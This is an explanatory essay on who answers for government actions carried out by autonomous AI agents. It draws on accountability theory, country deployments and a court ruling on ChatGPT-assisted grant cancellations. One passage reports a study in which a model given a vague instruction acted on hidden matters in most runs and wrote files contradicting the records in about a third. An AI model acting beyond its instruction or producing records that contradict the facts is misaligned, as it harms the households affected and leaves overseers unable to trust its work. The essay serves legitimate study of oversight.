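# Who answers when autonomous AI agents carry out government policy end to end

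## What does it take for someone to answer for a government action?

Government policy reaches people through administrative actions, such as granting a permit, refusing a visa, stopping a benefit or demanding money. Officials have traditionally carried out these actions, with computers taking over more and more of the calculation and record-keeping. Some governments are now giving parts of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email and payment systems. Execution is end to end when an agent handles every step from finding the case to enforcing the decision, and no human decides any single case. Policy that runs wholly in this way is still rare, so much of what scholars and officials write about it is argument or forecast.

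If an official stops someone's benefit by mistake, that person can ask the official why, appeal to a tribunal, or complain to a member of parliament, who can question the minister. Each route leads to a human who has to give some reply. Whether that is still true when an AI agent stops the benefit is partly a legal question and partly an ethical and political one, and it depends on what answering for an action involves.

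### Accountability

Politicians use the word accountability loosely, for almost anything good about government, which makes it hard to establish whether a given official is accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) therefore proposed a narrow definition, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) later applied to AI. Accountability in this sense is a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is entitled to an explanation, such as a court, a legislature, an auditor or the voters. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

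Giving an account has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, why. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt that the information is complete or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and consequences may follow, such as a fine, damages, a disciplinary measure, a resignation, or just a ruined public image. A forum with veto power can also block or amend the decision.

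Scholars have argued over whether the last stage, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens included it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes giving an account from non-committally supplying information. He avoided the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but may still be very effective at getting wrongs put right. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, auditors expose waste, parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. Much of the effect comes in advance, since ministers who expect hard questions often adjust a policy before anyone asks them.

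Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. An agency could publish an agent's complete log, the stored record of its instructions, inputs, intermediate steps and actions, and a forum might find it very useful. But nobody has given an account until a forum examines the log and can demand a justification from someone. The AI agent is also poorly suited to the role of actor. It can supply information and generate replies to questions, so it can play some part in the first two stages, but it has no salary, career or liberty to lose. *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), written by a British civil servant, quotes the rule in a 1979 IBM training manual that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be accountable.

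### The overpayment example

Take a benefits agency that must recover overpayments from 10,000 households. It could do the work with officials or with an agent.

| Step | With officials | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set the policy | Minister | Minister |
| Write the rule for finding and calculating overpayments | Analyst | Agent |
| Decide each household's case | Caseworker | Agent |
| Sign off the decision | Supervisor | Agent |
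| Take the money | Collections officer | Agent |
| Hear complaints | Reviewer | Agent |

Suppose also that 400 of the 10,000 demands are wrong because the agency's records list a one-off back payment as a monthly wage. These households appear to have earned too much, so they lose money they did not owe.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People will ask who is responsible for the 400 demands, and they may mean different things by "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the word's different senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which appears in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that he had a duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Hart listed four senses: role, cause, liability and capacity. For government action, a slightly different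 division helps: having caused the act, owing an explanation for it, owing repair, and deserving blame or punishment.

Causing is the broadest of these. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the outcome. The faulty record, the analyst's rule that relied on it, the caseworker's decision and the collections officer's deduction all pass that test. The agent also passes it in the other version of the programme.

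A person can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, called the ability to explain oneself "basic responsibility" and thought that earlier writers had been too preoccupied with blame. For Gardner, a person can explain an action by offering a justification or an excuse. A justification gives good reasons for the action. An excuse concedes that the action was wrong but gives good reasons for the state of mind that led to it, such as fear or confusion. Someone who says that the wind blew them into a stranger has offered neither, because the wind caused the collision but was not their reason for it. Similarly, an engineer who traces the 400 demands to a badly labelled database field has told the households what happened, but nobody has yet justified taking their money. An agent can generate a paragraph of reasons, but somebody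 must still defend those reasons to the forum as the agency's own.

Repair means refunding the money, correcting the record and perhaps paying compensation. The payer need not be at fault. Under vicarious liability, for instance, an employer pays for a wrong an employee committed. The agency could refund all 400 households without anyone admitting a mistake. Porter and colleagues leave public law out of their scheme, so it fits claims for damages better than court orders telling an agency to take a decision again.

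Blame and punishment have the strictest conditions. Under the conditions Porter and colleagues set out, a person is morally responsible only if they were a cause of the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. Criminal law usually requires intention, recklessness or knowledge. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person meets such conditions, because nobody controlled or could have foreseen what it did. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomous agents produce these gaps.

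AI systems can be causes, but Porter and colleagues hold that they cannot have legal or moral duties or bear liability or blame. No legal system treats them as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues argue that they are not moral agents either, since they cannot choose to act differently. An institution can answer for more, because the law recognises it as a person. Repair is therefore probably the part of responsibility that an agent-run programme threatens least, because the agency still exists and has a budget. It is harder to identify who should explain a decision or take the blame for it once the analyst, the caseworker and the other staff have gone.

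### What subordinates do besides the work

The job of the five officials between the minister's policy and the end of the complaints process is to recover money. They also do things that no job description needs to mention, most of which people notice only when something goes wrong.

Officials who carry out a policy make decisions, so they can refuse. A caseworker who finds a letter about a back payment in a file may decline to send the demand, and a supervisor may decline to sign it. The minister's instruction takes effect only if several people agree to carry it out.

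A person who decided a household's case can explain the decision, and a household that rings the agency can, in principle, reach that person. Burke contrasts a caseworker, who can describe their reasoning, with an agentic system, whose outcomes result from how people set, calibrated and monitored its goals. He adds that when a pattern of disadvantage appears, there may be no single decision to challenge.

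They can testify. A court or a parliamentary committee may call the analyst a year later and ask who knew about the faulty records and whether anybody warned the minister. Unlike explanation, testimony often concerns other people's conduct, including that of superiors.

Officials can report wrongdoing without being asked. A collections officer who has seen the same mistake forty times may go to the auditor or to a newspaper.

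Someone who answers for a government action can also be blamed or punished for it. An agency can dismiss a reviewer who closes complaints without reading them, and because reviewers know this beforehand, they may read more carefully.

None of this guarantees good conduct. A caseworker with a weekly quota may send every demand, and a frightened analyst may claim to remember little when questioned. But in the agent version these opportunities are mostly absent. The people who bought, configured and maintain the system could take over parts of these functions. An engineer can testify about the configuration, for example, but none of these people looked at a household's file and decided to take its money.

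### Ministers and the problem of many hands

Large organisations were hard to hold to account long before they had AI, and political systems developed rather blunt ways of dealing with this. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the agent against an office in which every official admits responsibility.

In the parliamentary model that Britain and several other countries use, the main form of accountability is ministerial responsibility. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to the executive, the political leadership that directs the administration. Ministers then delegate to civil servants. In return, civil servants answer to their minister, the minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament answer to voters at elections. Bovens calls this strategy "one for all". The minister takes the blame for everyone, and the lower ranks do not appear before outside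 forums, though their superiors can deal with them internally afterwards. This gives parliament an identifiable person to question, but the minister who answers for the 400 demands has probably never seen one.

Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In a later version of the argument, *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he added that philosophers had tended to overlook the problem because they pictured an official agonising alone over a dilemma. Time makes the problem worse because officials inherit rules from people who have left and leave behind rules whose results they never see, so an agency's conduct comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and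 orphaned decisions".

When many officials contribute to a government action, which is known as the problem of many hands, a forum can hold the minister responsible, as parliaments do. Courts and auditors often prefer to hold the agency responsible as a single body, because they then need not work out which official did what. Criminal law offers little help in holding agencies responsible. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government. A forum could also treat every member of the agency as equally guilty, which would be quick but, in most cases, plainly unjust. The remaining strategy is to judge each official by his or her own contribution. Bovens thinks this is the most morally defensible strategy, but it is slow and laborious because the forum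 has to separate the contributions of many officials.

Thompson defended that last strategy, and much of his case rebuts officials' excuses. Officials in the overpayment programme could use several of the excuses he examined in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The caseworker might plead that someone else would have sent the demand anyway, but that plea would excuse every other caseworker too, leaving nobody responsible. The head of the agency might plead ignorance of the back-payment error. Thompson replies that a senior official need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong reasons to work fast. An official who claims to have had no choice usually had options but disliked them all. Officials can therefore carry partial responsibility, in different degrees, far more often than inquiries find.

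Even so, Thompson concedes that after a forum has given each official the right share of blame, the harm may still be larger than all the individual faults put together. To cover that remainder, he proposes appointing named overseers, independent and well informed, to watch the organisation's structure and correct it, and to take the blame if they fail to do so.

Inquiries often do not even identify individual faults. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress set up a ten-member commission, which interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report in July 2004 without holding any individual accountable. As Thompson recounts, one of the co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Human bureaucracies already cause harms for which no individual answers, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on Thompson and Bovens to make this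 point against writers who treat the problem as new with machine learning. They claim that AI makes it more acute. In the example, there are at least five human officials whom a determined committee could call.

### Decision support, fixed rules and agents

Benefits offices have used computers for decades, and whether agents add anything new depends on which earlier systems they are compared with. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, object that research tends to treat "AI" as one thing, and sort government systems into five classes, from hand-coded rules to agents. For accountability, the main distinction is among systems that advise an official, systems that apply rules people wrote, and agents.

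A decision-support system produces a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to an official. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning model generates risk scores for screening child welfare cases. The overpayment agency might use such a model to rank households by the likelihood of an error, while the caseworker still decides. This arrangement keeps a human in the loop, which means that a person must review or approve the system's action before it takes effect. That person may rely too heavily on the score, but Santoro (2026) observes in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that there is a visible official with the authority to decide.

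Fixed-rule automation can remove that official. Programmers turn the benefit rules into code, and the computer applies them to every household the same way. Rystrøm and colleagues and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci both draw on earlier research into digital bureaucracy to describe how discretion moves from caseworkers to the people who write the software and manage the data. Those people are harder for the public to see, and some work for private contractors who will not disclose how a system works. The rules can also do unintended harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a program that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. But because the rule is written into the code, an auditor with access can find the six-month limit, and perhaps the person who chose it.

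With an agent, there may be no such line to find, because an official gives it an objective and it works out the steps. Burke says that older systems follow a script, while an agentic system generates its own. Suppose the minister's instruction is to recover what households owe, at reasonable cost and without causing hardship. Someone or something must then decide which records count as income, how small a debt is too small to pursue, what hardship means, and whether to write to people before deducting money. In the human version, the analyst and the caseworker decide these points. In a fixed-rule system, a programmer decides them in advance. The agent decides them as it goes along, possibly in different ways for different households and possibly without anyone having considered them.

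In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) make a similar argument about discretion. They write that earlier automation took it away from frontline staff, whereas agents built on large language models exercise it themselves, without a caseworker's professional norms or local knowledge. To test what agents do with it, they built four folders of realistic public-service records (a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme of waterway monitoring) and hid matters in them that needed attention, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. In 600 runs, ten models received the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of them mostly read the files without acting, and worked on one of the hidden matters in 3.1% of runs. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 87% of its runs and wrote a file that contradicted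 the records in 35%.

Most of these models were small or already old by the time of publication, and they could only change files in a static folder, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents a government might buy today. The differences between models are more informative. Depending on the model, the same sentence from the same official led to almost no action or to a great deal of it, some of it mistaken. If that holds for larger tasks, whoever chooses the model is making part of the policy, perhaps without realising it.

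Existing oversight does not suit AI agents very well. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies and found that data-protection and security units typically step in when something needs their approval, such as a new project or a new kind of data. They do not generally keep watching a system once they have approved it. Six interviews in one country cannot establish how common this is, but one-time approval works less well for a system given a goal than for one that follows a fixed rule, because the goal leaves open most of what the system will do. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Agentic AI addendum*, tells agencies to keep agents under human oversight and gives as an example a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people observe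 and step in when needed. This is weaker than keeping a human in the loop, and it is compatible with end-to-end execution because the observers need not decide any household's case.

In practice the types overlap. An agent may use a fixed-rule calculator to work out a debt, and an agency may add an approval step to an otherwise autonomous process. What the approver does then matters more than the mere presence of a human. A supervisor who reads a file and signs the demand has decided that case, while one who releases all 10,000 demands with a single click has only authorised the programme. The second supervisor could tell a committee why the programme went ahead, but could not explain why any one of the 400 households had to pay.

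## How much government work do AI agents already carry out?

Governments have announced much more agent-run administration than they have shown to be working. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government's work to agents by 2028, and Albania, China and Britain have smaller projects. US agencies list thousands of uses of AI, but these include ordinary tools for summarising text. Where a government has explained in any detail what its system does, it mostly advises, drafts or answers questions, and an official makes the decision.

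### The UAE's target

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed also said that AI models could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention. Read literally, the plan is for AI agents to do half of the national government's work end to end.

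The government also announced that for two years it will assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies on their ability to adopt agents, how quickly they put the new standards into practice, and their command of AI tools. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs it. The government plans to introduce agents in phases and assess their performance before using them more widely.

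It is hard to tell what half of a government means here, because sectors, services and operations are different things to count. A ministry could convert half of its services by choosing the simplest ones, or half of its transactions by choosing a few busy services. Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions through 1,633 services in the past year (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). If agents handled half of those transactions and got one in a thousand wrong, they would make about 154,000 mistakes a year.

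The government has also described the agents' role in different ways. In May the project still meant models that could make decisions independently, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended an August workshop whose core principle was "human leads, AI enables". The strategy the Cabinet approved in November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A service in which a caseworker reads an AI summary before deciding a case could count towards the November target, though it would hardly have met the April one.

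This may be loose drafting rather than a retreat, but it affects whether the target is achievable. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, thought the UAE could reach 50% if the figure included AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones with many users. He told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that trust, governance and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan, a research director at the market research firm IDC, said in the same article that the country had most of the computing power it needed. He expected redesigning procedures to be the hardest part and to take several years.

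### What the UAE has built so far

The government spent most of the programme's first five months preparing. At the May review, Al Gergawi said his team had begun identifying the requirements and mechanisms for the 50% shift. By September the government had surveyed, assessed and prioritised its services, operations and tasks. It left the use of agents to a second phase, according to TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*.

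In September the Cabinet approved one AI system for its own use, the Cabinet AI Adviser. Its 32 AI assistants analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. It supports decisions that ministers still make. Al Amir reports that the system will also track whether the Cabinet's decisions are being implemented. That would give ministers information about their departments that does not depend on the officials who run them.

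In November, besides the strategy, the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities can develop, run and share agents. Two days later the government announced the platform's first 17 partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

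The strategy's other targets are to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time government operations take by at least half, and improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. The accuracy target would matter most to a household that receives a wrong demand. But Gulf News gives no starting figure for it, and without one nobody outside the government can check whether officials have met it.

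The public will mainly encounter the programme through Mira, an assistant that the government unveiled on 23 November and plans to open to users in March 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services*). People will be able to ask for services in their own language and their own words, and the Cabinet has told all federal entities to connect their services to it. Such an assistant could pass an application to an official or to another agent for a decision. The difference matters a great deal for accountability, though applicants might not notice it.

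Some agents are probably at work in the UAE already. In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, described a system for monitoring the agents used in federal services, but the official announcements don't state how many there are or identify any decision that an agent makes alone. The evidence for end-to-end execution therefore still consists of a commitment and the platform and monitoring system that support it.

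### Who answers for mistakes in the UAE

The government announced a target for autonomous decisions without saying who would answer for them. The April announcement and the May review both name the people in charge of delivering the programme, but neither contains a rule on who must explain an agent's wrong decision, who must correct it, or who pays. Existing law on appeals and compensation presumably still applies, so someone could still be liable.

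Under this programme, ministers answer to the leadership that set the target, and they answer for adopting AI agents. This could discourage caution. Until complaints arrive, a minister who keeps a caseworker approving every demand for money will probably look slower than one who removes the caseworker.

Al Olama's monitoring system, which he calls a "control tower", is the most concrete safeguard the government has described. According to Khalil (خليل, 2026), in the Arabic-language newspaper report *عمر العلماء*, it records what agents do and how they reach decisions across the whole federal government, and both AI systems and employees can audit those records continuously. Someone would still have to justify the actions and decisions recorded.

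The control tower may also miss some kinds of mistake. Khalil reports that one of its purposes is to reduce the risk of agents leaving the course set for them. In the overpayment example, the agent that sends the 400 wrong demands is still on course, since it has followed its instructions using bad data. Whether an auditor would notice depends on whether the audit checks the records as well as the agent's use of them.

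Bad data could also spread further than it does now. At the April meeting, the Cabinet approved one policy that makes digital records the official source of core data and another that has entities collect data once and share it. The policies call for continuous checks on data quality and should spare people from submitting the same document repeatedly. But a wrong entry would reach the agents of every agency that relied on it, and each agency could truthfully say it had used the official record.

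FedAI adds to the problem of many hands. If one ministry adapts an agent that another ministry built on a shared platform with a foreign company's model, at least four organisations have contributed to the agent's decisions. In November, the Cabinet approved a new section on AI procurement in the federal government's financial policies. The section would be a natural place to divide liability between agencies and suppliers, but the announcement does not describe its requirements.

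In June, outside experts warned that the UAE's governance frameworks had to develop from policy documents into working controls, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026). Ranjan suggested sorting decisions in advance into those a system may make alone, those that need human review and those that people must lead. The August workshop covered "task classification frameworks", which may do this. If the government published the resulting list, people could at least find out whether an official had decided their case.

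### The US federal inventory

The United States has no comparable target, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, collects and publishes an inventory of federal agencies' AI uses. The April 2026 edition lists 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services drove the growth, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

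These totals do not show how many of the systems are agents that act without case-by-case approval. The number could be anywhere from none to several hundred, because the totals count every "use case" equally, whether it is a chatbot, a predictive model, a tool for summarising documents or something more autonomous.

Agencies classify 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning they can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. This count is more relevant to accountability, but the label depends on the stakes and not on how much the system does by itself, so a model that ranks disability claims for a human examiner could qualify. The Departments of Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security report 384 of the 445, according to figures in the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. This concentration is consistent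 with Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, which observes that the scale and pace of AI use vary significantly between agencies.

The inventory also omits some uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and does not require other agencies to list every use of AI that relies on off-the-shelf commercial products, though they must certify each year that such uses exist. The rule on commercial products is understandable, since much office software now includes AI. But software companies increasingly sell agents as features of products that agencies already own, so an agency might start using one without adding a separate inventory entry.

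Human approval can also disappear without anyone announcing an autonomous system. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is one official's opinion, and it does not establish that the department has stopped reviewing its systems' output. But end-to-end execution could plausibly come about this way, if an agency buys a system as decision support, loses the employees who were supposed to check it, and keeps using it. AI can also play a large part in a government action without being an agent. For example, some 1,400 humanities grants were cancelled with the help of ChatGPT.

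### Albania, China and Britain

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system an official title. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, helping people find services and obtain official documents. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a virtual minister that would make public procurement free of corruption, and said decisions on tenders would pass to it step by step. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

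The portal assistant was already in service at that point, but the government had only promised to give Diella power over tenders and had given no details of how people would oversee it. If Diella chose a winning bid, the losing companies would know which politician was responsible for the system, but he would probably not have compared the bids himself, so he could not explain the choice from his own knowledge.

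Chinese local governments have given routine work to AI systems. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI civil servants" built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They check and format documents, direct residents' requests to the right department, and turn interview records into first drafts of enforcement papers. The district described this as a working service, but the systems only assist officials, who still make the decisions. Futian's interim rules require a human guardian to supervise each system.

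The guardian is an identifiable person whom the district appoints before anything goes wrong, and the UAE's announcements include no equivalent. It is less clear what a guardian could explain, because someone who supervises a system that sorts thousands of requests may know its usual faults without having seen a particular request it sent to the wrong department.

Britain's best-known pilot is a service for citizens to use. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that the British government had chosen it to help build and pilot an agentic assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The first version is for people looking for work. It is meant to give career advice, help people find training, explain what support is available and direct them to the right service. The announced tasks do not include granting or refusing benefits, so officials and existing systems would still make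 those decisions.

Even so, an assistant like this could do harm that is difficult to appeal against. If it wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify for a payment, they may never apply, and there would then be no official decision for a tribunal to review.

### What current agents can do

Agents can already complete long pieces of work, so the limits of the technology don't fully explain governments' caution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It found that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most individual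 benefit cases would take a caseworker far less than 27 hours.

However, METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can check. Results are weaker on work that calls for judgement. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

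Epoch's research tasks are probably harder than most casework, so these scores do not show that an agent would fail at processing benefit claims. How the models failed may be more relevant than their scores. They tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A current agent should be good at calculating an overpayment from correct records, which has a checkable answer. The work that Epoch's models did badly is more like noticing that a "monthly wage" appears only once in a household's file and stopping to ask why.

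Reliability is a separate problem. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and no benefits agency could operate with that success rate. Shorter tasks usually have higher success rates, but a government sending out thousands of demands needs a very high one. An agent that decided 96% of the 10,000 household cases correctly would be far above METR's 50% threshold but would still send 400 wrong demands.

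## Who was made to answer when ChatGPT was used to cancel 1,400 US grants?

In the first three days of April 2025, scholars, writers and institutions received notices cancelling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had set up in January, had chosen which grants to cancel, partly by using ChatGPT. Grantees and scholarly associations sued. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* and rejected the argument that ChatGPT, not the government, had done any unconstitutional sorting.

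*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* is a precedent for treating an AI system's output as the government's own, though other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling. People wrote the question that ChatGPT answered, compiled the lists and sent the notices, so AI did not carry out the policy end to end. But the plaintiffs obtained the prompts, spreadsheets and emails and questioned the people involved under oath, so it is possible to work out what a court could have established if an AI agent had done everything.

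### How DOGE chose the grants

By law, the NEH's chairperson awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens. Outside experts and staff normally review each application first. The agency almost never took a grant back. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, and in those the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

In January 2025 the president signed executive orders telling federal agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology" as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

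Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE then took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He next looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin with yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

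Asking whether something relates "at all" to DEI encourages a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted its new exhibition to be "inclusive", the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have generated reasons for such answers because Fox's repeated questions implied which answer he wanted.

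Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons into his spreadsheets, combined them with the NEH's ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had produced any of the reasons. On 1 April he emailed Fox that a project should keep its money if the stated reason showed no DEI component. He also conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

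Fox then sent the notices from an address outside the NEH's email system. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, and DOGE staff typed his signature. One version of the notice stated that the NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT, and it invited grantees with urgent questions to write to McDonald, who had neither drafted the notice nor chosen which grants to cancel.

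DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden. It cancelled 1,057 for a supposed connection to DEI and the rest without that label, so ChatGPT's answers do not explain all of the cancellations.

### The defence that ChatGPT did the sorting

According to McMahon, the government's lawyers suggested that there was no real constitutional problem because ChatGPT, not the government, had classified grants by viewpoint. The passage she quotes from their brief makes a weaker claim, that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". If ChatGPT merely informed Fox, he classified the grants himself, which does little to help the government's case.

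The judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She reasoned that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and decided that any relation to DEI would count against a grant. She also noted that Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into his lists, and that neither he nor the government could identify one grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. She compared the defence to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief, an excuse that most lawyers caught with such citations have not made.

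Under questioning, Fox had also agreed with ChatGPT. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. He testified that it was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned marginalised female voices.

McMahon returned to the defence later in her opinion, when she considered discrimination by race and sex. She said that AI-generated classifications become the government's own when it adopts them in its official actions. This rule is harder to apply to an agent that classifies the grants and sends the notices itself than to a person who copies and pastes, because no official adopts the agent's answers afterwards. A court could say that the government adopted them in advance by putting the agent to work, and that is probably the better view under the general law of attribution. McMahon did not have to decide this, because Fox had plainly adopted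 ChatGPT's answers.

### What the court decided

The judge found the cancellations unlawful on three separate grounds.

The first was the right to free speech under the First Amendment. A government may choose its own messages, but when it funds private speech it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the speaker's viewpoint. NEH grants fund private speech, and Congress provided for disclaimers stating that the views in a funded work are not the agency's. DOGE had cancelled grants because it thought they expressed a pro-DEI viewpoint. It made no difference whether DOGE was right about a particular grant, so the whaling museum had as good a claim as a project that was about diversity. DOGE had also penalised grantees for a perceived association with the Biden administration, which the First Amendment forbids.

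The second ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Fox's search terms and hundreds of the reasons ChatGPT gave singled out projects by these characteristics. ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a series of talks on Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme for veterans in West Texas. A court will uphold a racial classification only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The government argued for a much more lenient test and said it had been rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon held that the cancellations failed even the lenient test, because a project's focus on Black or Jewish people does not show whether it has merit or wastes money.

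The third was that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants. Congress gave power over the agency's funding to the chairperson, and an executive order cannot give DOGE power that Congress did not. The government argued that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". The judge did not believe this and called his name on the notices "a fig leaf".

The government also argued that the case was in the wrong court because a cancelled grant was a contract dispute. Contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 belong to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to stop doing something. McMahon answered that the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's power, and that they wanted her to set the cancellations aside, not to award them money.

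That reasoning limited what she could order. She ordered the government to rescind the notices and inform every grantee of the ruling, and barred it from enforcing the cancellations or using them as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay anyone. If the NEH reinstates a grant and then fails to pay, the grantee may need to file a second lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims.

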